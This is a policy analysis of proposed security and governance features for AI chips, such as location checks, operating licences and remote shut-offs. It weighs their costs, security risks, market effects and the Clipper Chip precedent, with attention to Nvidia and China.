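The Center for AI Safety calls this a "Catch-22", since the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology won't work. It adds that prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia has called software-based location checks technically feasible. Representative Foster says Nvidia told him the same in private. By December 2025 Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own optional version of these checks, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location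 tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025).

After that, it is hard to argue that a location check is infeasible. "Untested" is still fair in one important respect, because a demonstration on a cooperative owner's machine does not show what happens when the owner tries to cheat. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that authenticated connections can solve the problem of false replies, but a smuggler might still attack the key or the network. The industry's objection is much stronger against operating licences and sealed hardware, which would require customers to trust a mechanism that could stop their chips.

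A trial could settle much of this without a worldwide mandate. CNAS wants the features introduced in stages and recommends paying outsiders to find flaws. As a first step, it suggests a public prize for breaking the security features on today's chips. An amendment from June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have the Commerce Department study the issue by consulting companies, analysing the costs and recommending mechanisms that are feasible and cost-effective.

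### Cost per chip

Rebuilding.tech values 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. The Center for AI Safety's figure of $5–7 billion for 140,000 smuggled chips implies about $36,000 to $50,000 each. The lower price is safer to use here because it makes any added cost a larger share of the chip's price.

Suppose a scheme covers 1 million chips for five years. The cheapest version uses the IAPS ceiling of $1 million. A more generous version has 500 servers at $25,000 a year, the ten BIS employees, and 20 firmware engineers for one year at $500,000 each. For hardened hardware, suppose 500 engineers work for four years at the same rate and each chip needs $500 of extra parts. The engineering and parts figures are illustrative guesses.

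| Scheme | Total | Per chip | Share of a $25,000 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check, IAPS ceiling | $1 million | $1 | 0.004 percent |
| Location check, large network and staff | $84.5 million | about $85 | 0.3 percent |
| The same plus hardened hardware | about $1.58 billion | about $1,585 | 6.3 percent |

The location check would still be inexpensive if the guesses about its cost were several times too low. The hardened version's cost is much more sensitive to such errors. If it also slowed each chip by 5 percent, a buyer would need about 5 percent more chips to do the same work, which would add roughly $1,300 for every chip in the original order.

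The cost per chip also depends heavily on how many chips share the cost of development. Spread over 10 million chips, the hardened version would cost about $610 each. Spread over 100,000, it would cost more than $11,000 each, or 45 percent of the chip's price. That would probably be too much for a special export model with small sales, or for a company that makes modest numbers of chips only for its own data centres. This is a practical argument for CNAS's proposal to put the security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, including those that never leave the United States.

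## Do the features make customers safer or more exposed?

Some of the features a regulator needs also protect customers. A customer can use attestation to detect tampered chips, and a trusted execution environment to hide data from a cloud provider. But a regulator may also want features that the chip's owner cannot disable, and Nvidia and some security specialists warn that hackers could use those against the owner. The warning is convincing for a remote shut-off but much less so for a signed location reply.

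### What buyers gain, and what they would pay for

Someone who spends $25,000 on a chip wants to know that it is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. Malicious firmware is dangerous because it runs beneath the server's ordinary software, where a virus scanner may not detect it. Attestation exposes most such changes by comparing the firmware with reference values from the chip's maker. It also exposes counterfeits, which lack a key certified by the maker. It cannot reveal a flaw in the maker's own firmware, because that firmware would match the reference values. Customers can get this benefit without a mandate, since Nvidia's check is free and open even to cloud customers who rent their chips.

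Trusted execution environments matter most to companies that use rented machines. An AI developer's most valuable property is often its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and a cloud company's staff could in principle copy them from a rented machine. With a trusted execution environment, the developer sends the weights in encrypted form and asks the chip to attest to the software it is running. The developer releases the decryption key only if the attestation is correct. The chip then decrypts the weights where the cloud company cannot read them, an arrangement the industry calls confidential computing.

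CNAS reports that leading AI developers want better confidential computing and physical security, and that some users already rely on protected hardware to train models together without showing each other their code or data. CNAS also expects research on these protections to help governance, because both require hardware that can resist attack by someone with physical access to it. The overlap is limited, because a developer with its own data centre will pay to keep out thieves and disloyal staff but has no commercial reason to protect a regulator's meter from its own tampering.

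Recovering stolen chips is the weakest of the claimed benefits. Even if a thief puts a stolen chip online, a location check would only tell the police which city to search. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown's CSET that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

A lock would deter thieves better, because a chip that won't run for them is hard to sell. CNAS credits the Secure Enclave, the security module in Apple's phones and laptops, with deterring theft in roughly this way. Data-centre owners might well pay for a similar lock if they held the key themselves.

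Customers may instead accept location checks to get access to chips. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems, has customers in Malaysia who now need export approval. Its head of global sales told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would adopt Nvidia's location tool if that helped those customers get approval. This benefit exists only because the government restricts access to the chips.

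### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025, is an opt-in service for keeping data centres running well. Its program reports the chips' power use, temperature, workload, memory and connection health, errors, and driver and firmware versions. It can't change the chips' settings. Nvidia has published the code so that customers can see what the program collects, and they can check by saving a sample of the output to their own machine.

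The readings go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where customers see them on a dashboard. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from all its users and plans to use it to predict failures. The Center for AI Safety points out that power readings could reveal when a developer is training a model, which is more sensitive than a rough location. This comparison is a good answer to customers who already share such readings, though a company may be happy to share data with its supplier and still object to sharing it with the US government. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Chip Security Act would leave location data with companies unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

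Nvidia's announcement was about maintenance, but the same tool can also estimate a chip's location. The location feature uses the chips' confidential-computing functions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but the company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

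Fleet Intelligence is still optional for most customers, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will have to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia said more than 100,000 chips were already covered, about as many as a single very large training cluster can contain. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the chip models and did not say what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would see the data outside audits.

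### The case against built-in controls

Nvidia objected to compulsory controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, soon after Chinese officials questioned the company about possible backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections, and a kill switch lets someone else turn the system off. Nvidia says its chips have neither and should never have either.

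Nvidia's main argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Engineers try to protect a system with several layers, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the next. But anyone who gains control of a kill switch can stop the chip, however good the other defences are. Nvidia adds that the law rightly requires companies to fix weaknesses, not create them. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that exposed protected data in many processors, industry and governments hurried to fix them.

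Nvidia also says its processors are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and warns that kill switches would destroy trust in American technology. It rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe function because the phone's owner chooses and controls that function. It says a hardwired switch is more like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

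The argument about single points of failure is strong against any remote shut-off. The list of uses is less persuasive because the main proposals concern data-centre chips and would not affect most scanners and cars, although a hospital might rent data-centre chips too. Nvidia's case is weak against a location check that the owner knows about and has agreed to. Nvidia itself made this distinction when it defended optional software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. Its new rule for neoclouds fits poorly with that defence, because consent means less when the alternative is to go without chips.

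The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, also objects to compulsory location checks. American and allied governments, armed forces and businesses buy the same chips that smugglers want. An attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where those chips are, or use the mechanism to break in and disrupt or disable them. The flaw could remain in old chips for years, and security teams already struggle to look after equipment that its makers no longer support.

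The group also fears that location checks will lead to kill switches. The Senate version of the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce and Defense departments study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. The Center for AI Safety replies that the bill says it can't be read as requiring a kill switch, though that is weaker than a ban on building one.

Any code that accepts messages from a network may contain a flaw, so the security objection is valid, but its importance depends on what the code can do. A location check only requires the chip to sign a random number. The Center for AI Safety says this would use the same secure channels as attestation, which would give an attacker little new to target. Code that can stop the chip is a far more attractive target.

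A leak of locations would do little harm to most commercial data centres, which are hard to hide anyway, but it could seriously harm a secret military site. Such a site would be safer staying offline and using the audits or certifications that the bill allows instead.

### The Clipper Chip

Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law both compare the proposals to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with a backdoor for the government. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found its best-known flaw. According to his *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), AT&T announced a device in 1992 that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls, and the government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative that would still let investigators listen to calls, and persuaded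 AT&T to switch. The White House announced the scheme on 16 April 1993 as "a voluntary program", according to a report from the computing society ACM (1994).

The chip worked like this:

1. Two telephones agreed on a fresh key for each call, the session key, and encrypted the call with a cipher that the NSA kept secret.
2. The chip also sent a 128-bit block of data for investigators. It held the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors or changes. The chip encrypted the session key with a key of its own, then encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all the chips shared.
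3. Investigators with a wiretap recorded the call and the block. They opened the block with the family key and read the serial number.
4. Two agencies each held half of every chip's own key. Investigators obtained both halves, put them together, and used the result to decrypt the session key and then the call.

In 1994 Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption but prevent the government from decrypting their calls. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a valid block, but it did not have the other chip's own key, so it could test only the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a user could try made-up blocks on a chip until one passed, which took about that many attempts. The other telephone would accept the block, but it would contain nothing useful to investigators.

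The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says this flaw allowed "unauthorized access" through the backdoor. By Blaze's account, it let users escape the wiretap but did not let outsiders hear calls. It is therefore poor evidence that hackers will exploit government access. It is better evidence that owners will find ways around a control they dislike, which is a separate problem for supporters of governance features.

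Clipper became a federal standard in February 1994, according to a course reading from MIT OpenCourseWare (2005). It was defunct by 1996, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Blaze thinks it would have failed even without the flaw. The government would have had to guard a growing database of users' keys, which any foreign spy would have wanted. Clipper also required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt calls for almost nothing, and AT&T's version cost more than $1,000. Criminals had no reason to buy a phone designed so that the government could tap it, and many researchers distrusted a secret cipher. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with Clipper.

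The Clipper scheme was less voluntary than the White House made it sound. American law treated encryption products as munitions, and the government would not license the export of encryption it couldn't break, but it offered to let companies export Clipper products freely. A manufacturer could refuse to use Clipper, but it would lose foreign sales. CNAS's plan to reward governance features with easier exports uses much the same incentive, and this may be the closest parallel between the two cases.

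### How far the comparison reaches

The most serious complaint about Clipper was that it gave the government access to what people said. That complaint does not apply to attestation, location checks and operating licences, because they do not require anyone to see a customer's data or model. Their other differences from Clipper depend on the feature.

| Feature | Is it secret? | Can the owner refuse it? | Can it disable the chip? | What could a thief do with one stolen key? |
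|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper Chip | The cipher was; the government's access was not | Only by buying another product | No | With the family key, read serial numbers but not calls |
| Signed attestation or location reply | No | Yes, unless a law or the seller requires it | No | With one chip's key, forge that chip's replies |
| Operating licence | It need not be | No | Yes, when the licence runs out | With the issuer's key, license any chip |
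| Remote shut-off | It need not be | No | Yes, at once | With the issuer's key, stop every chip that can receive the command |

The hardest of these questions for a location reply is whether the owner can refuse to send it. The Center for AI Safety says the chip's owner would control the software. A smuggler could therefore turn it off, so a regulator has to follow up when a chip doesn't reply. The chip would keep running even without replying, so an honest customer whose network failed would have to answer questions but would not lose computing power.

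A thief who stole the maker's key, which certifies every chip's key, could do more damage. The thief could create fake chips that passed as genuine, use them to answer location checks, and trick developers into sending model weights to a machine that falsely appeared to have a trusted execution environment. But customers already face that risk wherever they rely on attestation, and the thief still couldn't use the key to send a "stop" command in reply to a location check.

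Firmware updates are a harder case for Nvidia's argument. A thief with the maker's signing key could write malicious firmware that every chip of that design would accept. Nvidia's chips may have no kill switch, but their owners already depend on the company to guard a key that could be used to make one. The main protection is that owners normally decide when to install an update. A remote shut-off would remove that protection because it is designed to work against the owner's wishes.

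A location check can also become a way to shut chips off. If the firmware stopped a chip after a month without a successful check, the check would in effect be an operating licence, and a network failure could halt an honest customer's work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law is right to worry about this, since adding the shut-off might take only a firmware update on chips with a reliable clock. Congress could require chips to respond to location checks and forbid automatic shut-offs, and customers would have good reason to ask for both in the same law.

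An operating licence is somewhat safer than a remote shut-off because the chip does not accept a command to stop. Someone who stole the issuer's key could give smugglers free licences but could not immediately switch off anyone else's chips. Honest customers could still lose the use of their chips if a cyberattack on the issuer, a lost key or a political dispute prevented renewals. With monthly licences, all the customers' chips would stop within a month unless the issuer recovered. Yearly licences would allow more time for repairs, but would also let a smuggled chip run for up to a year.

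## Would a chipmaker that ships these features lose sales?

A chipmaker would probably lose few sales by adding a location check, because most buyers have no comparable chip to switch to. It would lose more sales by adding an operating licence or remote shut-off, mainly among governments and companies that fear a dispute with Washington. The loss also depends on whether competitors must add the same feature. Opponents often cite China's reaction in 2025 to alleged tracking and shut-off functions in Nvidia's H20 chip, but several other problems were hurting H20 sales at the time.

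### How a feature could cost a sale

A buyer who worries that a feature could cause harm will value the chip less, by roughly the chance of the harm multiplied by its cost. The buyer will switch if this reduction is larger than the chip's advantage over the next best product.

Suppose a chip is worth $3,000 more to a data-centre owner than its nearest rival, after allowing for price. The owner thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a political dispute will block the chip's licence renewal, which would cost $50,000 in equipment and lost business. The expected loss is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000, so the owner still buys the chip. If the chance were 10 percent, the expected loss would be $5,000 and the owner would switch. A location check cannot stop the chip, so a serious loss is much less likely. If the chance were 0.1 percent, the expected loss would be $50.

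John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks buyers would care more than this. He said in Marketplace's *Should the U.S. put location trackers on AI chips?* that many potential buyers would rightly be uncomfortable with the surveillance, and that requiring trackers could backfire if the aim is to preserve America's lead in AI. He added that people in China have more reason to invest locally when good American AI is harder to get, though that is an objection to export controls in general.

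A chipmaker would lose sales over buyers' discomfort with these features only if those buyers had an alternative. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. Few people would pay that if they could legally buy something nearly as good.

A working location check would also end chipmakers' sales to smugglers, a loss they have little reason to mention. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, which comes to $16.5 billion at $25,000 each. This figure is rough because newer chips cost less for the same computing power. Losing a customer also costs a chipmaker little while chips are scarce, and Nvidia could have sold many of the smuggled chips to someone else. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief, Colette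 Kress, said that cloud companies had sold out of capacity.

### Acting alone or together

If only one American chipmaker adds an unpopular feature, it can lose customers to a domestic competitor. If the law requires all American chipmakers to add it, those customers have to buy a foreign chip to avoid it. If every country in the leading-edge supply chain agrees to require it, they have to buy an older or weaker chip.

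The table below uses invented numbers for two similar American firms, A and B, which each start with 100 sales. Twenty of each firm's customers would switch to an equally good chip without the feature if they could get one. Only five would accept a weaker foreign chip, and none would go without a leading-edge chip altogether. Adding the feature costs a firm the profit on one sale. In return, regulators license ten sales they would otherwise refuse.

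| Who adds the feature | Customers A loses | Licensed sales A gains | Cost to A | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A alone | 20 | 10 | 1 | 89 | 120 |
| All US firms | 5 | 10 | 1 | 104 | 104 |
| Firms in every supply-chain country | 0 | 10 | 1 | 109 | 109 |

Firm A will not add the feature alone, because its result would fall from 100 to 89. If firm B already had the feature, A still would not add it voluntarily, because it would get 104 with the feature and 120 without it. B is in the same position, so neither firm adds the feature, even though each would get 104 instead of 100 if both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a law that binds both firms would solve it.

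Both firms would still oppose the law if it brought no new sales, because each would end up with 94 customers. They would also oppose it if foreign chips became good enough to attract ten of each firm's customers, which would leave each with 99. An international agreement would prevent that loss to foreign chips, at least until a country outside the agreement, most likely China, could make competitive ones.

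Nvidia is less exposed than firm A because it has no equal competitor, and in 2026 it started to act alone. By July it had more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly also have to join a monitoring programme to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The requirement that neoclouds abroad use Nvidia's location tool followed on 30 November.

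Nvidia still reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103 percent more than a year earlier. Turning away customers therefore did no visible damage, though the location requirement is too new to have affected sales. Nvidia was also under heavy political pressure over smuggling, so its choice is weak evidence of what a chipmaker would do without that pressure. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee on 3 December that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government had to work together. That fits the logic of the table, but it was also convenient for Huang, who was defending Nvidia's record.

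### China and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to sell in China under American export rules. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the chip (Fortune, 2025). The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technologies were already mature (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*). Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) takes the remark about lawmakers as a reference to the Chip Security Act.

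Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor, and no public evidence contradicts it. A proposal in Congress was therefore enough to cause suspicion and trouble for a chip that apparently did not have the feature.

Sales in the following months fell far short of Nvidia's estimate. In late August 2025 Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, according to Fortune (2025). It sold about $50 million worth, or 1 to 2.5 percent of that estimate. The shortfall equaled roughly 3 to 9 percent of the company's $57 billion revenue for the quarter. Kress blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

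Fear of tracking cannot explain all of this, because American rules had already interrupted the trade. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, and Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and related commitments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended on 27 July, four days before the summons. In August the Trump administration said it would allow sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, but by the end of the month it had not published a rule putting this into effect.

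China's government had other reasons to discourage purchases. On 15 July the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that America would not sell China even its third-best chips and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that senior Chinese officials found this insulting. Within a week the internet regulator had told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s. It cited security, but had not yet summoned Nvidia. China's economic planning agency, which had long wanted the country to make its own chips, then advised companies to stop buying any Nvidia chips.

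News reports disagree about how strict this guidance was. Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases* cites a report that the regulator ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases. Business Standard, citing Reuters, says officials discouraged purchases without forbidding them. The officials worried that the information Nvidia asks buyers to submit to the US government could include client data. A buyer could have that worry about any chip that needs an export licence, whatever its features.

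The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Buyers in those areas also have the most to fear from a foreign off-switch. The guidance also affected Nvidia's competitor AMD, according to a source cited in The Asia Business Daily's *China Issues Guidance to Companies Restricting Use of Nvidia H20*, although the regulator's complaint was about Nvidia. In September the regulator told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, which several had planned to buy in the tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). This looks more like a general policy against American chips than a reaction to a particular feature.

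China's later treatment of the H200 supports that reading. The H200 is a more powerful chip of the same Hopper generation as the H20, so a government that believed Nvidia had hidden an off-switch in the H20 should have been at least as worried about the H200. Washington allowed H200 sales to China with a 25 percent fee, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August 2026 China was letting some in under import licences. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

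In August Nvidia assumed it would have no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the quarter to October, but it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products there, about 2 percent of its total revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia then stopped the shipments. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) dates the announcement to 17 November, a day after Washington issued new export rules.

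Both governments can therefore allow or block these sales for reasons unrelated to chip features. China's summons is good evidence that a feature can give a hostile government a public reason to refuse a product, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many sales a chipmaker would lose because of the feature itself.

### What happened to American cloud companies after 2013

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large American internet companies. Many people expected foreign customers to leave. That August Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. He got the lower figure by assuming that they would eventually lose 10 percent of the foreign market to European and Asian competitors,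 and the higher figure by assuming 20 percent. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought American customers would leave too, and put the possible loss at $180 billion.

Customers did not abandon Amazon's cloud business, the largest of its kind. Its revenue grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016, according to the company's accounts. Some buyers elsewhere did leave, most visibly the German government, which announced in 2014 that it would end a network contract with the American company Verizon.

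Despite these figures, the forecasts may still have been right, because Castro predicted a loss compared with what the companies would otherwise have earned. A fast-growing company can lose a tenth of its foreign customers and still quadruple its revenue. But American cloud companies still grew very quickly after the disclosures, even though the complaint was that a government could read customers' data, which is far more serious than knowing which country a chip is in.

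The disclosures affected most of the big American providers at once, so the closest match in the table is a rule for all US firms. Worried customers could only switch to a smaller foreign provider, and most evidently preferred to stay. The comparison is less reassuring for an operating licence, because cloud companies could respond with stronger encryption and data centres in Europe. A chipmaker could not offer a similar remedy if the law required it to keep control of the licence.

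### Buyers in partner countries

CSIS is more worried about trust among partner countries than about engineering costs. It argues that customers could come to see American chips as tools for enforcing American law abroad, especially in countries that want to control their own infrastructure. Foreign suppliers could then present themselves as neutral, and CSIS thinks companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit. It compares the risk with European countries' second thoughts about the American F-35 fighter jet.

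CSIS concedes that these companies might win customers without better products. For now the danger is limited, because a slower chip would be a serious disadvantage to a developer training a large model. A ministry that wants to run a modest AI system on its own premises has less need for speed and may care more about who can switch the system off. Chipmakers that ship these features would probably lose customers like this first. They could lose others later if neutral suppliers used that early income to improve their chips.

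### Sales that the features could win

The ten licensed sales in the table represent buyers whom a regulator would refuse or limit without some proof that the chips will stay where they are. According to Capacity's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*, one precedent is the Commerce Department's Validated End User programme for foreign data centres with approved safeguards, and it could cover customers in China and India. CSIS recommends easier access for foreign buyers who volunteer for verification, though its proposal does not require a feature in the chip.

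Honest buyers in places such as Malaysia, where BIS mainly fears resale, have the most to gain. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", though he did not yet know whether the new export rules would slow business. If a location check shortened the wait for a licence, a chipmaker could make sales that those rules would otherwise delay or prevent.

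Buyers who need no licence, such as the large American cloud companies that buy chips for use in the United States, would gain no market access from the feature. To keep their business, a chipmaker would have to make it cheap and harmless enough to ignore, or useful for their own security.

China is the hardest market to open with these features. The US government might license more sales there if the chips could report their location, but the Chinese government could refuse the chips for the same reason.

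## Would the controls push China and others to build their own chips?

Governance features would probably add little to China's effort to build its own AI chips. The Chinese government decided to build them long before 2022, and it now limits purchases even of American chips without such features. The effect could be larger in countries that buy American chips freely today, especially if a feature let the US government disable a chip. The closest precedent is the American satellite export rules of 1999, which drove away some customers in friendly countries, though researchers disagree about how many.

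### The extra push

The argument is that a governance feature would give foreign buyers a new reason to distrust American chips, so some of them, or their governments, would spend more on other chips. That money would help the other chipmakers improve. Eventually many of the world's AI chips would have no governance features, and the people the rules were meant to restrain could buy those. CNAS (2023) had a similar worry about AI hardware policy in general, that if chip firms lose their market dominance, a key lever for governing AI will weaken.

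Export bans and subsidies already give Chinese companies strong reasons to buy Chinese chips, so the only spending on those chips that counts against governance features is the extra spending the features would cause.

Suppose that losing access to American chips would cost a company $10 billion. An alternative would then be worth up to $10 billion multiplied by the chance of losing access. A Chinese company might put that chance at 60 percent because of export bans, and a German company at 2 percent. Now suppose an operating licence adds a separate 5 percent chance of being cut off. The Chinese company's risk rises to 1 − (0.40 × 0.95) = 62 percent, which justifies spending another $200 million. The German company's risk rises to 1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9 percent, which justifies spending another $490 million. These numbers are invented, but in general a new risk matters less to a buyer who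 already expects to lose access.

The example leaves out one way a licence is worse than a ban on sales. A licence could also stop chips the buyer already owns from working. A location check would hardly change what either company spends.

Governance features could reduce the pressure on China and others to build their own chips, but only if the US relaxed its export bans in return, as CNAS proposes.

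### A buyer who is barred

Alibaba cannot legally import Nvidia's Blackwell chips into China. If the US government allowed sales of a version with governance features, Alibaba might buy it and spend less on Chinese chips. It would have a commercial reason to do so, because Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chipmaker, also competes with it in cloud computing. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) makes this point about several Chinese technology companies.

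But Alibaba also needs Beijing's permission. The United States has opened sales of the H200, a chip it used to ban, but by November 2026 about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The chips were still in demand. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

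Chips with built-in controls could give companies barred from buying US chips less reason to support Chinese chipmakers. They would do much less to weaken the Chinese government's motive, because it is unlikely to welcome chips that Washington could control.

### A buyer who is free to buy

The same Chinese companies can buy some weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Washington required an operating licence for those cards, the companies would get nothing in return and would have a new reason to prefer Huawei's chips.

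Huawei's history shows how strong the motive to develop domestic chips can become when a buyer loses access altogether. The United States cut the company off from American technology, including chips, in 2019, and in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. But a complete cut-off is a much greater shock than a new chip feature, and it still took four years to produce that result.

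A company in Germany or Japan has less reason to fear a cut-off, but its suspicion could also increase more, as in the example above. It is unlikely to design its own chip, but it could more easily support a European supplier or persuade its government to fund one.

### A buyer choosing between American and Chinese suppliers

Countries in Southeast Asia and the Gulf can in principle buy chips from either the United States or China. Brookings cites the technology analyst Timothy B. Lee, who warned that countries facing burdensome American rules would turn to China as its chips improved. Lee was writing about the Biden administration's proposed limits on how many chips each country could buy, not about controls built into the chips.

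Nvidia itself also sets limits on cloud companies in these countries. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. A Malaysian provider might well prefer a location check to a limit on its customers, if it could choose. If it had to accept both, the check would be one more reason to consider other chip suppliers.

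Buyers in third countries who want an alternative to American chips would not find much for now, because China's chipmakers cannot supply even their own market. A Malaysian buyer who fears pressure from the US government also might not feel much safer depending on China. The argument that controls would push third countries toward Chinese chips will become more serious if China starts to export large numbers of good AI chips.

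### China's policy before and after 2022

China set a goal of relying less on foreign technology in its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 and its national AI strategy of 2017, and repeated it in its two latest five-year plans. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that this strategy long predates the American chip controls of 2022, and CNAS (2025) says that Xi Jinping was backing efforts to replace Nvidia well before the controls.

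Beijing has done this in other industries too. Brookings compares chips with payment cards. In the early 2000s China refused to license Visa and Mastercard for domestic payments, even though their networks were better than that of the local company, UnionPay. Mastercard did not process a domestic payment there until 2024, and by then UnionPay was just as good. China accepted years of worse service to build up a competitor, without an American export ban forcing it to.

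The controls still seem to have sped up China's chip development. In a January 2026 ranking of China's top 50 AI companies, chip firms took seven of the first ten places. Rupert Hoogewerf, who runs the ranking, partly credited tighter American export restrictions, according to Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026). In Brookings' view, Beijing also learned from Washington's repeated policy changes on the H20 not to rely on any American chip. An operating licence would give Beijing more reason to avoid American chips, because it would make a later cut-off easier.

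Beijing has been flexible when it needs foreign chips. In July 2026 officials told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. Total approvals were expected to stay below 200,000, and companies were to give priority to Chinese chips for inference (running a trained model). Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China still aimed for self-sufficiency in the long term. Beijing seems to buy American chips where Chinese ones fall short and to replace them as soon as it can. A governance feature might make it buy fewer American chips, but would not change that plan.

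### Would more sales keep China dependent?

Some American officials have argued that selling chips to China will slow China's own chip industry. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, comes with large libraries of ready-made code, and engineers who have learned it are reluctant to start again on another system. On this view, each sale Nvidia loses pushes Chinese developers toward Huawei, including any lost because of governance features.

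Janet Egan of CNAS disagrees in *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (Just Security, September 2025), which compares an AI chip to a generator. A manufacturer can't control a generator after selling it, and the owner can switch to another brand, whereas an electricity company can raise its prices or cut off the supply. Chinese developers can likewise use Nvidia's chips while preparing to switch to Chinese ones. DeepSeek, for example, trained its models on American chips while adapting its software to run them on Chinese chips.

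Egan's best evidence comes from American companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind once relied on Nvidia but moved most of their work to other chips without political pressure. Chinese companies, which do face such pressure, can probably do the same. But Anthropic and Google had good alternatives, made with the best manufacturing technology in the world, and Chinese companies do not. The comparison shows that companies can overcome the software barrier, but it is weaker evidence about how soon Chinese companies can get enough good chips.

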